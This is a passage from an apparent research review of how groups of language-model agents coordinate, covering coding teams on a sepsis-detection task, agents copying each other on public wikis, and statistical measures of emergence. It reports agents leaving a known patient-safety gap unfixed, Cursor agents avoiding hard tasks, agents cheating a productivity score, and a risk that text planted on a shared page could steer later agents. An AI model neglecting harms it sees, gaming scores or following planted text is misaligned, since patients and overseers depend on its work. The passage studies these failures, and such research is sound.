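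The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. This table shows each alternative's gain over the basic team, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
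| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and what they did next. With Mythos Preview, teams ran the complete program on real data and noticed the missing cases less often than single agents did, even though each team had nine agents that could have done so. When a team did discover the harm, its agents were also less likely to try to fix it. Some named another agent who should deal with it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility,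 after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and let it edit any file. The document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's modules. So a general instruction to fill gaps worked less well than giving the job to one agent. Web2BigTable's orchestrator similarly assigned one worker to look for missing concerts.

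Group chat is a closer test of emergent coordination, because it let the agents see more of each other's work without assigning anyone the missing check. It closed most of the gap between a team and a single agent with Mythos Preview, less than half of it with Opus 4.7, and none of it with Opus 4.6. More capable models may therefore make better use of visible information. However, flagging issues was one of the chat's intended uses, so agents that raised a problem may have been following instructions.

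Averaged across models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the basic team. After the researchers adjusted statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the agents chose whether to test, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The same adjustment hardly changed the benefit of the safety document on its own, which suggests the document made coders more cautious within their modules without leading anyone to look for the gap.

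Results from a second task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, were weaker. The teams' disadvantage ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of the overall difference, which was not statistically significant. Adding a safety lead alone gained only 1.5 points, so naming a responsible agent evidently does not close the gap on every task.

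The agents' restraint may have been reasonable. A coder that rewrites other agents' modules whenever it disagrees with them can also do harm, and training encourages models to stay within their instructions. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of visibility, because the basic team also differed from the single agent in many other ways. It does show that agents can leave a serious problem unfixed even when the evidence is in a workspace they all share.

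Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a similar problem at Cursor, where nobody had deliberately given the agents conflicting goals. Engineers first gave all their coding agents equal status and a shared file in which to see what others were doing and claim tasks. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and "no agent took responsibility for hard problems or end-to-end implementation". The engineers then adopted a hierarchy in which planners created tasks and workers carried them out, which worked better. This is one company's account of its own system, with no controlled comparison, but in that account the agents could see the hard work and chose easier tasks.

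### Counting the gaps that workers fill

None of these experiments measures how many unassigned gaps workers fill with and without a visible board, though this would be fairly easy to do. An experimenter could assign each of eight workers ten rows of a table of 90 bridges and leave the last ten rows unassigned. The workers would need to be allowed to go beyond their own rows, but not told to look for gaps.

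A worker with time to spare might fill rows at random, so the test should measure how often workers that go outside their assignments pick an unassigned row, as well as how many unassigned rows they fill. Each worker has 80 rows outside its assignment, and ten of those are unassigned, so a worker choosing without information about its peers should pick an unassigned row about 12.5% of the time. If the rate is well above that with a shared board and close to it with private ones, the workers are using the shared board to find the gaps. If they rarely go outside their assignments in either condition, their recorded reasoning may help show whether they overlooked the blank rows or saw them and left them alone.

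A second version of the test could leave out the row names, so that workers see only the existing entries and have to work out which bridges are missing. Comparing the two versions would show how much of any success came from having the row names as a checklist.

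## Whether workers copy what succeeds or what they happen to see

Workers readily copy what they see, even when it is no better than the alternatives. It is harder to show that they copy a method because it worked, since a successful method usually also takes up more space in the shared store. On some tasks, teams of agents that could see each other's scores did much better than the same number of agents working separately, but their prompt told them when to adopt a peer's approach. Copying can also make a group explore less than its members would alone.

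### The same note with different results

In the suspension bridge example, worker 3 names an engineering database beside its entries, and worker 2 then switches to that database. Worker 2 may have switched because worker 3's rows looked complete, because that database was the first source it saw named, or because it was about to try that database anyway.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting a note in the table. In some runs, the note reports that a worker tried the database and found nearly every span length it needed. In others, it reports that the worker found almost none. In the remaining runs, there is no note. The database is the same throughout, so its real quality can't explain any difference between the conditions. Suppose 50% of workers use the database after the report of success, 42% after the report of failure and 20% without a note. The increase from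 20% to 50% then splits into two parts:

$$0.50-0.20=\underbrace{(0.42-0.20)}_{\text{visibility}}+\underbrace{(0.50-0.42)}_{\text{news of success}}=0.22+0.08.$$

Most of the increase comes from seeing the database named, even in a discouraging note. An experimenter who compared only workers shown the report of success with workers shown no note would attribute all 30 points to learning from success.

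The split depends on how much the report of failure reduces workers' use of the database. If some workers avoid the database because of that report but would have tried it after only seeing its name, visibility accounts for more than 22 points. A fourth condition, in which the note names the database without giving a result, would measure this. A small experiment could also easily detect the effect of visibility but miss the effect of success. If each worker is an independent trial, about 35 workers per condition are enough to make a 22-point difference twice its standard error, but an 8-point difference needs about 300.

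### Copying on a public wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a timed question about public statistics, then several variations on it with waits in between. Agents that had reached the later questions posted them on a wiki with their answers, so that other agents on the same task could prepare. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or built the wikis for them. Agents remembered nothing after their runs, so information could pass from one batch to the next only through the wiki pages.

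De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the public record of these edits to estimate how much of the agents' behaviour copying could explain. The record includes the full text of each page after every edit, so they could reconstruct what an agent could have seen before it wrote, either on the page itself or in a feed of the latest edits across the wiki. The analysis covers the 5,929 edits made by the 1,201 usernames that edited at least one page about the test questions.

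In their first edit on such a page, 403 usernames created a new page and 798 added to an existing one. Among the pages in the last 100 lines of the feed, an agent's chance of choosing a page was close to that page's share of the lines, so agents chose a page with 20 of the 100 lines about a fifth of the time. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportion.

De Marzo and colleagues found that agents' choice of page depended much more on how visible the page currently was in the feed than on how many agents had already used it. A page with many recent edits has usually also had many users, but the two could be separated because old edits drop off the feed. Among pages with 3 to 11 earlier users, a page's chance of being chosen rose about eightfold as its number of lines in the feed went from one to ten. Among pages with 3 to 8 lines in the feed, the chance rose by a factor of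 about 2.3 once a page had a few users, then stayed flat up to fifty users.

A very simple model concentrates agents on a few pages nearly as much as the real wiki does. Each simulated agent creates a page with probability 0.26, the rate on the real wiki, and otherwise picks one of the last 100 lines of the feed at random and edits the page listed there. The edit lists the page again at the top of the feed, so the next agent is more likely to pick it. In the model, 19% of pages gather at least five users and 0.5% at least forty, compared with 21% and 0.7% on the wiki.

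De Marzo and colleagues conclude that an agent picks a visible line without evaluating the pages. However, OpenAI's system gave the same task to many agents at about the same time, which could produce a similar pattern without copying. If a fifth of the active agents have one task, roughly a fifth of recent edits will be to that task's page. The next agent will also have about a one-in-five chance of having that task and needing that page. Agents would then choose pages in proportion to how visible they are, even if every agent looked only for its own task. A stronger test would compare how agents chose among several pages for the same task.

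A similar doubt applies to the agents' usernames. They consisted of pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", and the 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. In the model for names, each newcomer combines three pieces, copying each from one of the last 30 names 93% of the time and inventing it 7% of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and its most common piece appears 477 times, compared with 432. But the researchers chose the 7% rate to match these two wiki figures, so only the rest of the distribution tests the model.

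Copies of one model might also call themselves "Agent" or "Helper" without seeing anyone else do so. But a fixed habit can't explain why names changed from day to day, or why new names resembled the last 30 much more than the 30 before those. The tasks might explain some of this, since "OECD" was a common part of names on 20 June and the OECD was one of the sources of the test questions.

### A formula for habit and copying

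The agents' wording provides better evidence of copying, because many of the alternatives mean the same thing. For example, some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others called it "#4". De Marzo and colleagues tracked 17 such pairs. If $\rho$ is the share of form $A$ among the uses already on the page, the probability that the next agent writes $A$ is approximately

$$P(A\mid\rho)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho.$$

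The constants $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are floors that represent habit. An agent writes $A$ with probability $\mu_A$ even when every earlier use on the page is $B$, and writes $B$ with probability $\mu_B$ when every earlier use is $A$. When agents saw only "#4" on a page, they still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Suppose the floors are 0.05 for "R4" and 0.04 for "#4", and 70% of the uses on a page are "R4". The next agent then writes "R4" with probability $0.05+0.91\times0.70\approx0.69$, which is almost the same as the share already on the page.

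The two floors add up to 0.09 on average for names coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and 0.28 for typographic habits such as writing "1,234" or "1234". This order makes sense because a model already has a default way of writing numbers, but is unlikely to produce a name that other agents have just invented without having seen it.

In 348 cases, most uses on the page had one form and most of the last 30 uses across the wiki had the other. Agents followed the page in 72% of these cases. As a result, each page was fairly consistent but pages differed from one another. When De Marzo and colleagues simulated this, the probability that two uses matched was 0.15 higher on the same page than on different pages, compared with 0.19 higher on the wiki. They say each of their models has one free parameter, but this one has two floors for each of the 17 pairs,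 so its fit is less surprising than the page model's.

The record does not include what agents read, so it can be used only to find which visible text best predicts an agent's writing. An agent's writing could match a page it never opened if both reflected the same task. The page predicts the writing better than the feed does, which makes a wiki-wide trend an unlikely explanation, but only an experiment that changed the page could rule out other shared causes.

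By copying each other, the agents came to share a vocabulary, but they did not produce an index of the wiki's pages, which would have helped every later arrival. At the end, the wiki had 3,769 live pages with only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no incoming link. Agents can only copy what one of them has started, so the index remained unbuilt, much as hard problems remained unsolved when Cursor's coding agents avoided them. Each agent also had little to gain from building an index, since half of the usernames were active for two hours or less.

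### Following a majority about nothing

The wiki researchers could not control what agents saw. In an earlier laboratory experiment, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did control it, using a choice with no right answer (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024). Each agent in a group starts with one of two opinions, with meaningless names such as "k" and "z". At each step, the software selects one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The software also swaps the two names at random between steps, so that a model's preference for one letter can't decide the result.

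Let $m$ be the number of agents that hold the first opinion minus the number that hold the second, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(\beta m)+1\bigr],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 70% of the group hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.4. An agent then chooses that opinion with probability 0.69 if $\beta=1$, which is close to the proportional copying on the wiki. If $\beta=3$, the probability is 0.92, and a modest majority quickly becomes unanimous.

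In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew. The researchers estimate that Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4 Turbo agents in groups of up to about 1,000. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the group sizes are probably out of date.

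The agents' only information was the list of opinions, and neither option was better, so they could follow only what was visible. The prompt called the others "your friends" and required a choice, but the results changed little when the researchers varied the wording for the most advanced models. The experiment therefore shows that agents will copy without any sign of success, but like the pairs of words on the wiki, it can't show whether they would ignore such a sign if they had one.

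### When some options pay more

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), sixteen agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, searched a 101-by-101 grid for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent saw every cell that its three neighbours in the network had tried and the payoffs they got, so it could have copied the most successful choices. But He and colleagues found that the agents' copying was "largely positional rather than payoff-conditional", meaning that it depended little on the payoffs of the neighbours' cells.

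*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and its payoff. In 93.2% of the cases the researchers could compare, when an agent running GPT-OSS-20B (a smaller model from the same family) used a copied option, that option had a higher average payoff than the best one the agent had found itself.

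This figure doesn't show that the agents chose options for their payoffs. If most of the group has already settled on good options, a peer picked at random will usually have one too. To measure how well agents select, researchers would have to compare the options the agents copied with those they saw but didn't copy. The two results are compatible because agents may copy with little regard for payoffs and still benefit if their peers are doing well.

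Agents sometimes check whether a peer's information is useful to them. In another part of the function-prediction experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, the prompt announced a message board but did not mention other agents or ask for messages. The researchers varied whether the five agents in a run had the same functions to predict. With 16 tests per function, groups running GPT-6.1 Sol posted 3.4 times per run before first reading a peer's message when they shared no functions, and 3.6 times when they shared all of them. After the first reading, they posted 7.7 times when they shared none and 31.8 times when they shared all. In one run without shared functions, an agent replied that a peer's values did not match its own, then finished alone.

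So these agents responded to the content of the messages as well as to their presence. Access to the board also raised scores substantially for three of the 13 models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1. But Eichhorn and colleagues recorded only which messages agents opened, not whether the agents used them, and their account of how data and methods spread relies on a close reading of a few runs.

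### Teams that can see each other's scores

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that sharing successful work helps a group. It compares teams of identical agents with the same number of agents working separately, and judges each group by its best result. Team members shared files, including a log of findings and a record of every score, and no orchestrator assigned their work.

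| Task | Measure | Team | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, three agents | Games solved | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, five agents | Games solved | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Packing shapes, three hours | Share of area filled | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| Compressing a classifier, four agents | Size in bytes (lower is better) | 1,957 | 3,160 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, two agents | Tasks passed | 60.67% | 62.36% |

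ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. About 33 separate agents would have been needed to match the solve rate of a team of five. The teams solved only four of the 25 games in any trial, but some of their gains over separate agents were large. They solved one game in 65% of trials, although none of 64 agents working alone had solved it.

The packing scores are for the best of 20 teams of three and the best of 60 agents working alone, so both conditions had 60 agents. The compression result comes from a single team and four separate runs. The compression task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy, and the team's version was also smaller than the best human one, at 2,461 bytes.

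Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent 1 would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent 2 would need four hours and then two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share the first solution as soon as either has it, agent 1 finishes the first stage after one hour and agent 2 finishes the second two hours later, for a total of three. In general, if $X_{ij}$ is the time that agent $i$ needs for stage $j$,

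$$T_{\text{separate}}=\min_i\sum_j X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_j\min_i X_{ij}.$$

The team can't take longer than the separate agents if agents can tell when a stage is finished and can all continue from the same solution. Failure of the first condition may explain the result on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its official test runs only after the agents have stopped, so they often can't tell which partial solution is better. The comparison there also favours separate agents, because two of them leave two solutions, either of which can pass, while a team leaves one.

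In the model, copying can also waste a team's effort. If five agents end up following only two different lines of search, they progress as fast as a team of two. Under Park and colleagues' assumptions, they take two and a half times as long to finish as they would with five independent lines.

### What the prompt told the teams to do

Much of this behaviour was scripted. Each agent claimed a numbered slot by creating a folder, and the file system let only one agent create each folder. Under the prompt's instructions, agents had to choose an approach that no agent in a lower-numbered slot had taken, log every score and share findings with evidence. They had to keep their own approach unless another "clearly beats it on a measured, reproduced result", their own was blocked, or the run was ending. Even then, they had to keep one real difference. If these agents adopted successful methods more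 often than unsuccessful ones, they were following instructions.

On ARC-AGI-3, the software also regularly made any agent that was ahead wait for its slowest teammate before taking another game action. Waiting agents could still read and write notes, so they had time to learn from each other before using up their actions. Agents working separately had no such pauses.

Some of the instructions, such as the rule to switch to a different kind of approach after three attempts without improvement, might also help an agent working alone. The prompt with these rules was added for team members. If the separate agents had no equivalent, part of the difference comes from advice about searching rather than from seeing peers' work.

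Park and colleagues tested whether the size of the budget explained the results on two games. On the game that no single agent had solved, a team of five ended at 65%, while one agent with five times as many actions as each team member never passed 10% on the same measure. When five agents each had only a fifth of the normal number of actions, the team did worse than one agent with the normal number. Sharing therefore helped only when each agent could also explore by itself. No experiment hid the scores while leaving the methods visible, or removed the rule about adoption, so the effect of success can't be separated from the effects of visibility and the prompt.

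The best packing run suggests that a strict rule of copying only what had succeeded would have hurt. One agent proposed placing each shape where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for about half an hour. A second agent took up the idea before the log showed it succeeding. It rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to use. This version became the basis of the record score.

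Something similar happened in the compression task. Three agents switched to the fourth's design within ten minutes of its first qualifying result, which looks like copying success. Later, one agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970. It combined the two instead of dropping its own, which led to the final 1,957-byte version. The packing run was the best of 20, and only one team attempted the compression task, so these cases can't show how often reviving a weaker idea improves the result.

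### What a group loses by copying

Social scientists studied this problem before language models. In Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulations, which He and colleagues summarise, simple agents searched for good solutions while copying their neighbours in a network. Good solutions spread fast in densely connected networks, but all the agents could settle on one before any of them found a better one. Agents in less connected networks kept a wider variety of solutions and could do better on complex problems.

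Mason and Watts found the opposite with people in 2012, using the grid search that He and colleagues later gave to language models. Groups in networks with shorter paths between members earned more, even when the problem was complex. Mason and Watts thought the results differed because their participants copied only partly and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the group for fast communication to be useful.

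Language models may have less of this natural variety. In the experiment by He and colleagues, agents with the standard prompt tended to start at the centre of the grid, so their neighbours learned little from the first round. Adding a sentence asking them to choose their first cell at random raised the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Shorter paths helped only when the prompt included this sentence. *TerraLingua* (2026) cites a similar finding that groups of language models innovate most when they are only partly connected.

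Jha and colleagues measured the loss directly by comparing groups of agents that could look at peers with groups that could not. With peer access, GPT-OSS-20B agents soon used far fewer options, and their total reward over 100 rounds was 20.7% lower. For two other models, the reward was 1.5% and 4.0% higher, but all three used their computing budget less efficiently. Some of that loss came from agents thinking about whom to copy until they had no budget left to act.

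The task rewarded learning from peers, since a simple algorithm earned more when it could see other agents' choices. But when the researchers forced agents to try something new on a random 15% of turns, the groups that could look at peers still did not reliably beat those that could not, so a lack of exploration was only part of the problem.

The same narrowing appeared when agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves. With GPT-OSS-120B, the instructions that five agents were using at the end of a run descended from an average of one early revision, compared with 4.83 when the agents had no access to peers. Copying reduced the cost of learning but did not clearly improve accuracy at a given cost.

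The timing of agents' looks at their peers may matter as much as the frequency. Jha and colleagues allowed each agent exactly four looks, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. Agents running GLM-5.3-Flash finished 2.42 percentage points higher with the looks spread out. By the later looks, their peers had improved on the original instructions, so there was more worth copying.

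Sharing can broaden what a group produces. Pal, Wang and Buehler put hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated world where they could build devices and reuse or extend those that others had left. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), which summarises the work, most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device rather than heard about one from another agent. Groups that shared a world built a broader and more resilient range of devices than a strong baseline of isolated searches, though isolated search remained competitive for the single best device. It is hard to tell whether such agents copy what succeeds or what they happen to see, because an agent that sees a working device sees the method and its success together.

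A group can also settle on whatever its first member happened to write. Under the copying formula from the wiki, a page whose first writer used "R4" has a larger share of "R4" on average than a page whose first writer used "#4". If every later writer follows the formula, this gap starts at 1 and shrinks to roughly $n^{-(\mu_A+\mu_B)}$ after $n$ uses. For a coined name, whose floors add up to 0.09, the gap is still about 0.7 after 100 uses. For a typographic habit, whose floors add up to 0.28, it falls to about 0.3 because agents keep returning to their own way of writing.

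The wiki researchers consider this a safety problem. Someone who writes on a page before the next batch of agents arrives could influence all of them without access to their models or prompts, and none of the new agents would remember an earlier convention. But the study measured choices of page, name and wording, which had no correct answer. An agent can check a false statistic against its source, and the study did not test whether agents would copy one as readily as they copied "R4".

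## Statistical tests for whether a group is more than separate workers

Statistical tests can detect structure in a group's behaviour that its members' separate behaviour doesn't explain. A positive result doesn't establish that the members coordinated, because members that never interact can also produce one. The most developed tests for language models come from a guessing game in which agents could not see each other's guesses. The clearest sign of alignment in that game appeared when agents were prompted to complement the group.

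### Emergence without a measure

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) surveyed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models. Only a few clearly defined how to measure it. Most described the behaviour in words and reported the most notable cases. In one project, for example, researchers let agents run for a long time in the video game Minecraft and then picked out what looked interesting. Such reports make it hard to distinguish coordination from coincidence, or from what a capable model would have done anyway.

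La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that biologists also recognise a flock of birds by watching it. Observation can reveal behaviour worth studying, but it can't settle the cause. The skipped row in the log, for example, had five possible explanations. La Malfa and colleagues want a definition that evidence could refute. They suggest separating behaviour that serves the agents' given objectives, such as finding a way to cheat a productivity score, from cases in which a new objective appears. This distinction sorts emergent behaviour into kinds but doesn't measure how far a group's members coordinate.

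*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) proposes such a measure. It is based on information theory, the mathematics of how much you can learn about one quantity from another.

### Information that workers share or carry jointly

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about an outcome $Y$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, which Lowe and colleagues used to measure signalling, is the average fall in this entropy once $X$ is known:

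$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose two workers each hold an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only one bit still has a 50% chance of guessing the outcome, so neither bit alone carries any information about it. Together the bits determine the outcome, so they jointly carry one bit of information about it. All of that information is synergy, meaning that it is available only from the two bits together.

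Now suppose both workers hold a copy of the same random bit, and the outcome is that bit. Each copy carries one bit of information about the outcome, and the two together still carry only one, so all of the information is redundant. If worker 1 held the bit and worker 2 held an unrelated one, the information would be unique to worker 1.

Most cases mix these kinds. Partial information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

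$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn},$$

where $I(X_1;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2$. An older measure, interaction information, gives only synergy minus redundancy, as *Multivariate information measures* (2011) explains, so a value of zero can hide equal amounts of both. The decomposition keeps them apart but grows quickly. With three sources it already has 18 terms, which is one reason Riedl works mainly with pairs of agents.

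The three equations contain four unknowns, so researchers must also choose a definition for one of the parts. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. This gives the expected answers in both examples above, but definitions can disagree elsewhere. Suppose the outcome is 1 only when both random bits are 1. Together the bits carry 0.811 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone carries 0.311. Under the common definition, the synergy is 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply a different definition to the same case and get 0.311 bits. They acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose.

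### Predicting the group's future

To study a group over time, let $X_{k,t}$ be what member $k$ does in round $t$, and let $V_t$ be a signal that describes the whole group. Let $V'$ be the value of the same signal $\ell$ rounds later. The time-delayed mutual information $I(V_t;V')$ measures how well the signal predicts its own future. The practical criterion subtracts what each of the $n$ members predicts separately:

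$$\Psi=I(V_t;V')-\bigl[I(X_{1,t};V')+\dots+I(X_{n,t};V')\bigr].$$

If $\Psi$ is positive, the group signal carries more information about its own future than the total from adding up what each member's signal carries separately. For example, suppose two workers' bits change at random each round, but whether they match stays the same. If the group signal is whether the bits match, it carries one bit of information about its own future and each worker's bit alone carries none, so $\Psi=1$.

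A negative score is inconclusive. If ten workers all hold copies of one random bit and keep it, the signal's current value gives one bit of information about its next value, but so does each worker's bit. The score subtracts this shared information once for each worker, so $\Psi=1-10=-9$. *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which introduced the criterion, therefore treats a positive value as sufficient but not necessary for emergence in its technical sense.

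That technical sense doesn't require members to interact, however. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, studied particles that move at random along a line, with or without springs connecting them. Take ten particles with no springs, let $V$ be their average position, and predict it at twice the elapsed time. Their formulas give

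$$\Psi=\tfrac12\ln 2-10\times\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{20}{19}\approx 0.35-0.26=0.09$$

in natural units, or about 0.13 bits. The score is positive because each particle's position is a better guide to the average when the other positions are also known. Liardi and colleagues suggest describing such a signal as "statistically autonomous". The same problem could affect Riedl's game, where the group signal is also a sum of what the members do.

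Riedl's other main measure, emergence capacity, doesn't use a group signal. It is the synergy that two agents' current states have about the pair's joint next state, reported as the median over all pairs. It too can be positive without interaction. Suppose two workers each start with a random bit and keep it. Together, their current states give two bits of information about the pair's next state, and each gives one bit alone. The common definition counts one bit as redundant even though the workers' bits are unrelated, which leaves one bit of "synergy". The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result.

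### Ten agents and a hidden sum

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents running GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

On the project's web page, Riedl (2026) gives an example in which ten agents' guesses must sum to 55. If all ten guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, so identical agents go back and forth and never reach the target. The group can reach 55 if five agents guess 5 and five guess 6. Riedl measures each agent's deviation from an equal share by subtracting a tenth of the target from its guess. The group signal $V$ is the error in the sum.

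There were 200 groups under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt described the game and told agents to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback still allowed.
- The persona prompt added a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to consider what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt.

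A preliminary experiment with 7,150 groups varied the group size and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. Random differences between copies evidently help to break the deadlock, so reaching the target does not by itself prove coordination.

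### What each shuffle destroys

A null model for this game has to simulate groups whose members don't coordinate. Riedl creates such groups by shuffling the real data, which can be laid out as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. For example, if agent A guesses 5, 6, 5, 6 and agent B guesses 6, 5, 6, 5, their guesses add up to 11 in every round.

A row shuffle randomly swaps the guesses within each round. The sum is still 11 every time, but column A now mixes guesses from both agents. This removes any lasting role, such as usually guessing low, without changing the group's results.

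A column shuffle, as the main text describes it, shifts agents' columns in time relative to one another. If B's column moves by one round, both agents guess 5, then both guess 6, and their sum alternates between 10 and 12. Each agent keeps its own pattern over time, but B no longer compensates for A. If the real data score higher than nearly all the shuffled versions, the score depends on something the shuffle destroyed.

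Riedl's appendix describes a different column shuffle, and the results section also refers to shuffling in blocks. This version cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them, moving all the agents' guesses together. It keeps the compensation within each round but breaks up each agent's own pattern over time. Two workers whose bits change only occasionally, and independently of each other, could score higher than this null model without interacting, because the reordering destroys the persistence that makes their next states predictable. The time shift would leave their score about the same, so a positive result against the block shuffle is weaker evidence of coordination than one against the time shift.

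To reduce this problem, Riedl removes a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses before testing. As a stricter check, he simulates agents that only follow binary search and analyses how the real agents differ from them.

### Results by prompt and model

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. The p-values are from tests of whether scores across all groups tend to exceed those from shuffled data. $I_3$ is the information that three agents' current guesses jointly provide about the next group error.

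| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, p-value | $1.5\times10^{-16}$ | $6.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| $I_3$, p-value | 0.974 | 0.846 | $3.5\times10^{-14}$ |

The instruction to complement others made the group's next error much more predictable from a few agents' guesses, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a shared goal. But emergence capacity was significant in fewer than half as many groups as with personas alone, and three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the agents converging on a stable but "informationally redundant" arrangement. The project page describes both emergence criteria as significantly elevated under the instruction, which doesn't fit these figures.

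Agents did become more distinct. Riedl tested whether models fitted the data better when they allowed each agent its own average deviation and its own rate of change. More groups showed such differences between agents with personas than without, and still more did with the added instruction. Riedl found no detectable difference between groups given different sets of personas.

Yet the proportion of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Each cell below lists the results for the plain prompt, personas, and personas with the instruction, in that order.

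| Model | Groups that succeeded (%) | Practical criterion, p-value | Emergence capacity, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11, 14, 5.5 | 0.011, 0.233, 0.068 | 0.252, 0.020, 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53, 59, 61 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.006 | 0.110, 0.012, 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60, 75, 71 | 0.215, <0.001, <0.001 | 0.006, 0.193, 0.003 |
| Qwen3 | 51, 71, 58 | 0.052, 0.010, <0.001 | <0.001, <0.001, <0.001 |

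Personas raised the success rate for all four models, but adding the instruction lowered it for three of them. A positive score may also mean little in practice. For example, Llama 3.1 8B groups given the plain prompt passed the practical criterion at 0.011, but 89% of them failed the task, mostly by alternately overshooting and undershooting.

Qwen3's agents often got stuck reasoning about how the others might be guessing, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. Besides stopping them from getting stuck, this instruction may have helped the groups, because an agent that holds its guess steady makes the others' task easier.

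People seem to discover that strategy unprompted. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with human groups in the same game, including a version where the feedback also gave the size of the error. In that version, 19% of people in groups of 10 to 17 kept one guess for an entire game, compared with 4% in groups of two or three. No agent did so under any condition. The model groups also overcorrected, typically changing their sum by about 14 when the error was 10, while human groups changed theirs by about 8.

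This didn't always make models slower. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", groups of two or three agents usually finished sooner than human groups of that size. Still, a count of agents that hold steady is much easier to interpret than a synergy score, and it measures a role that clearly helps in this game.

### Synergy, redundancy and success

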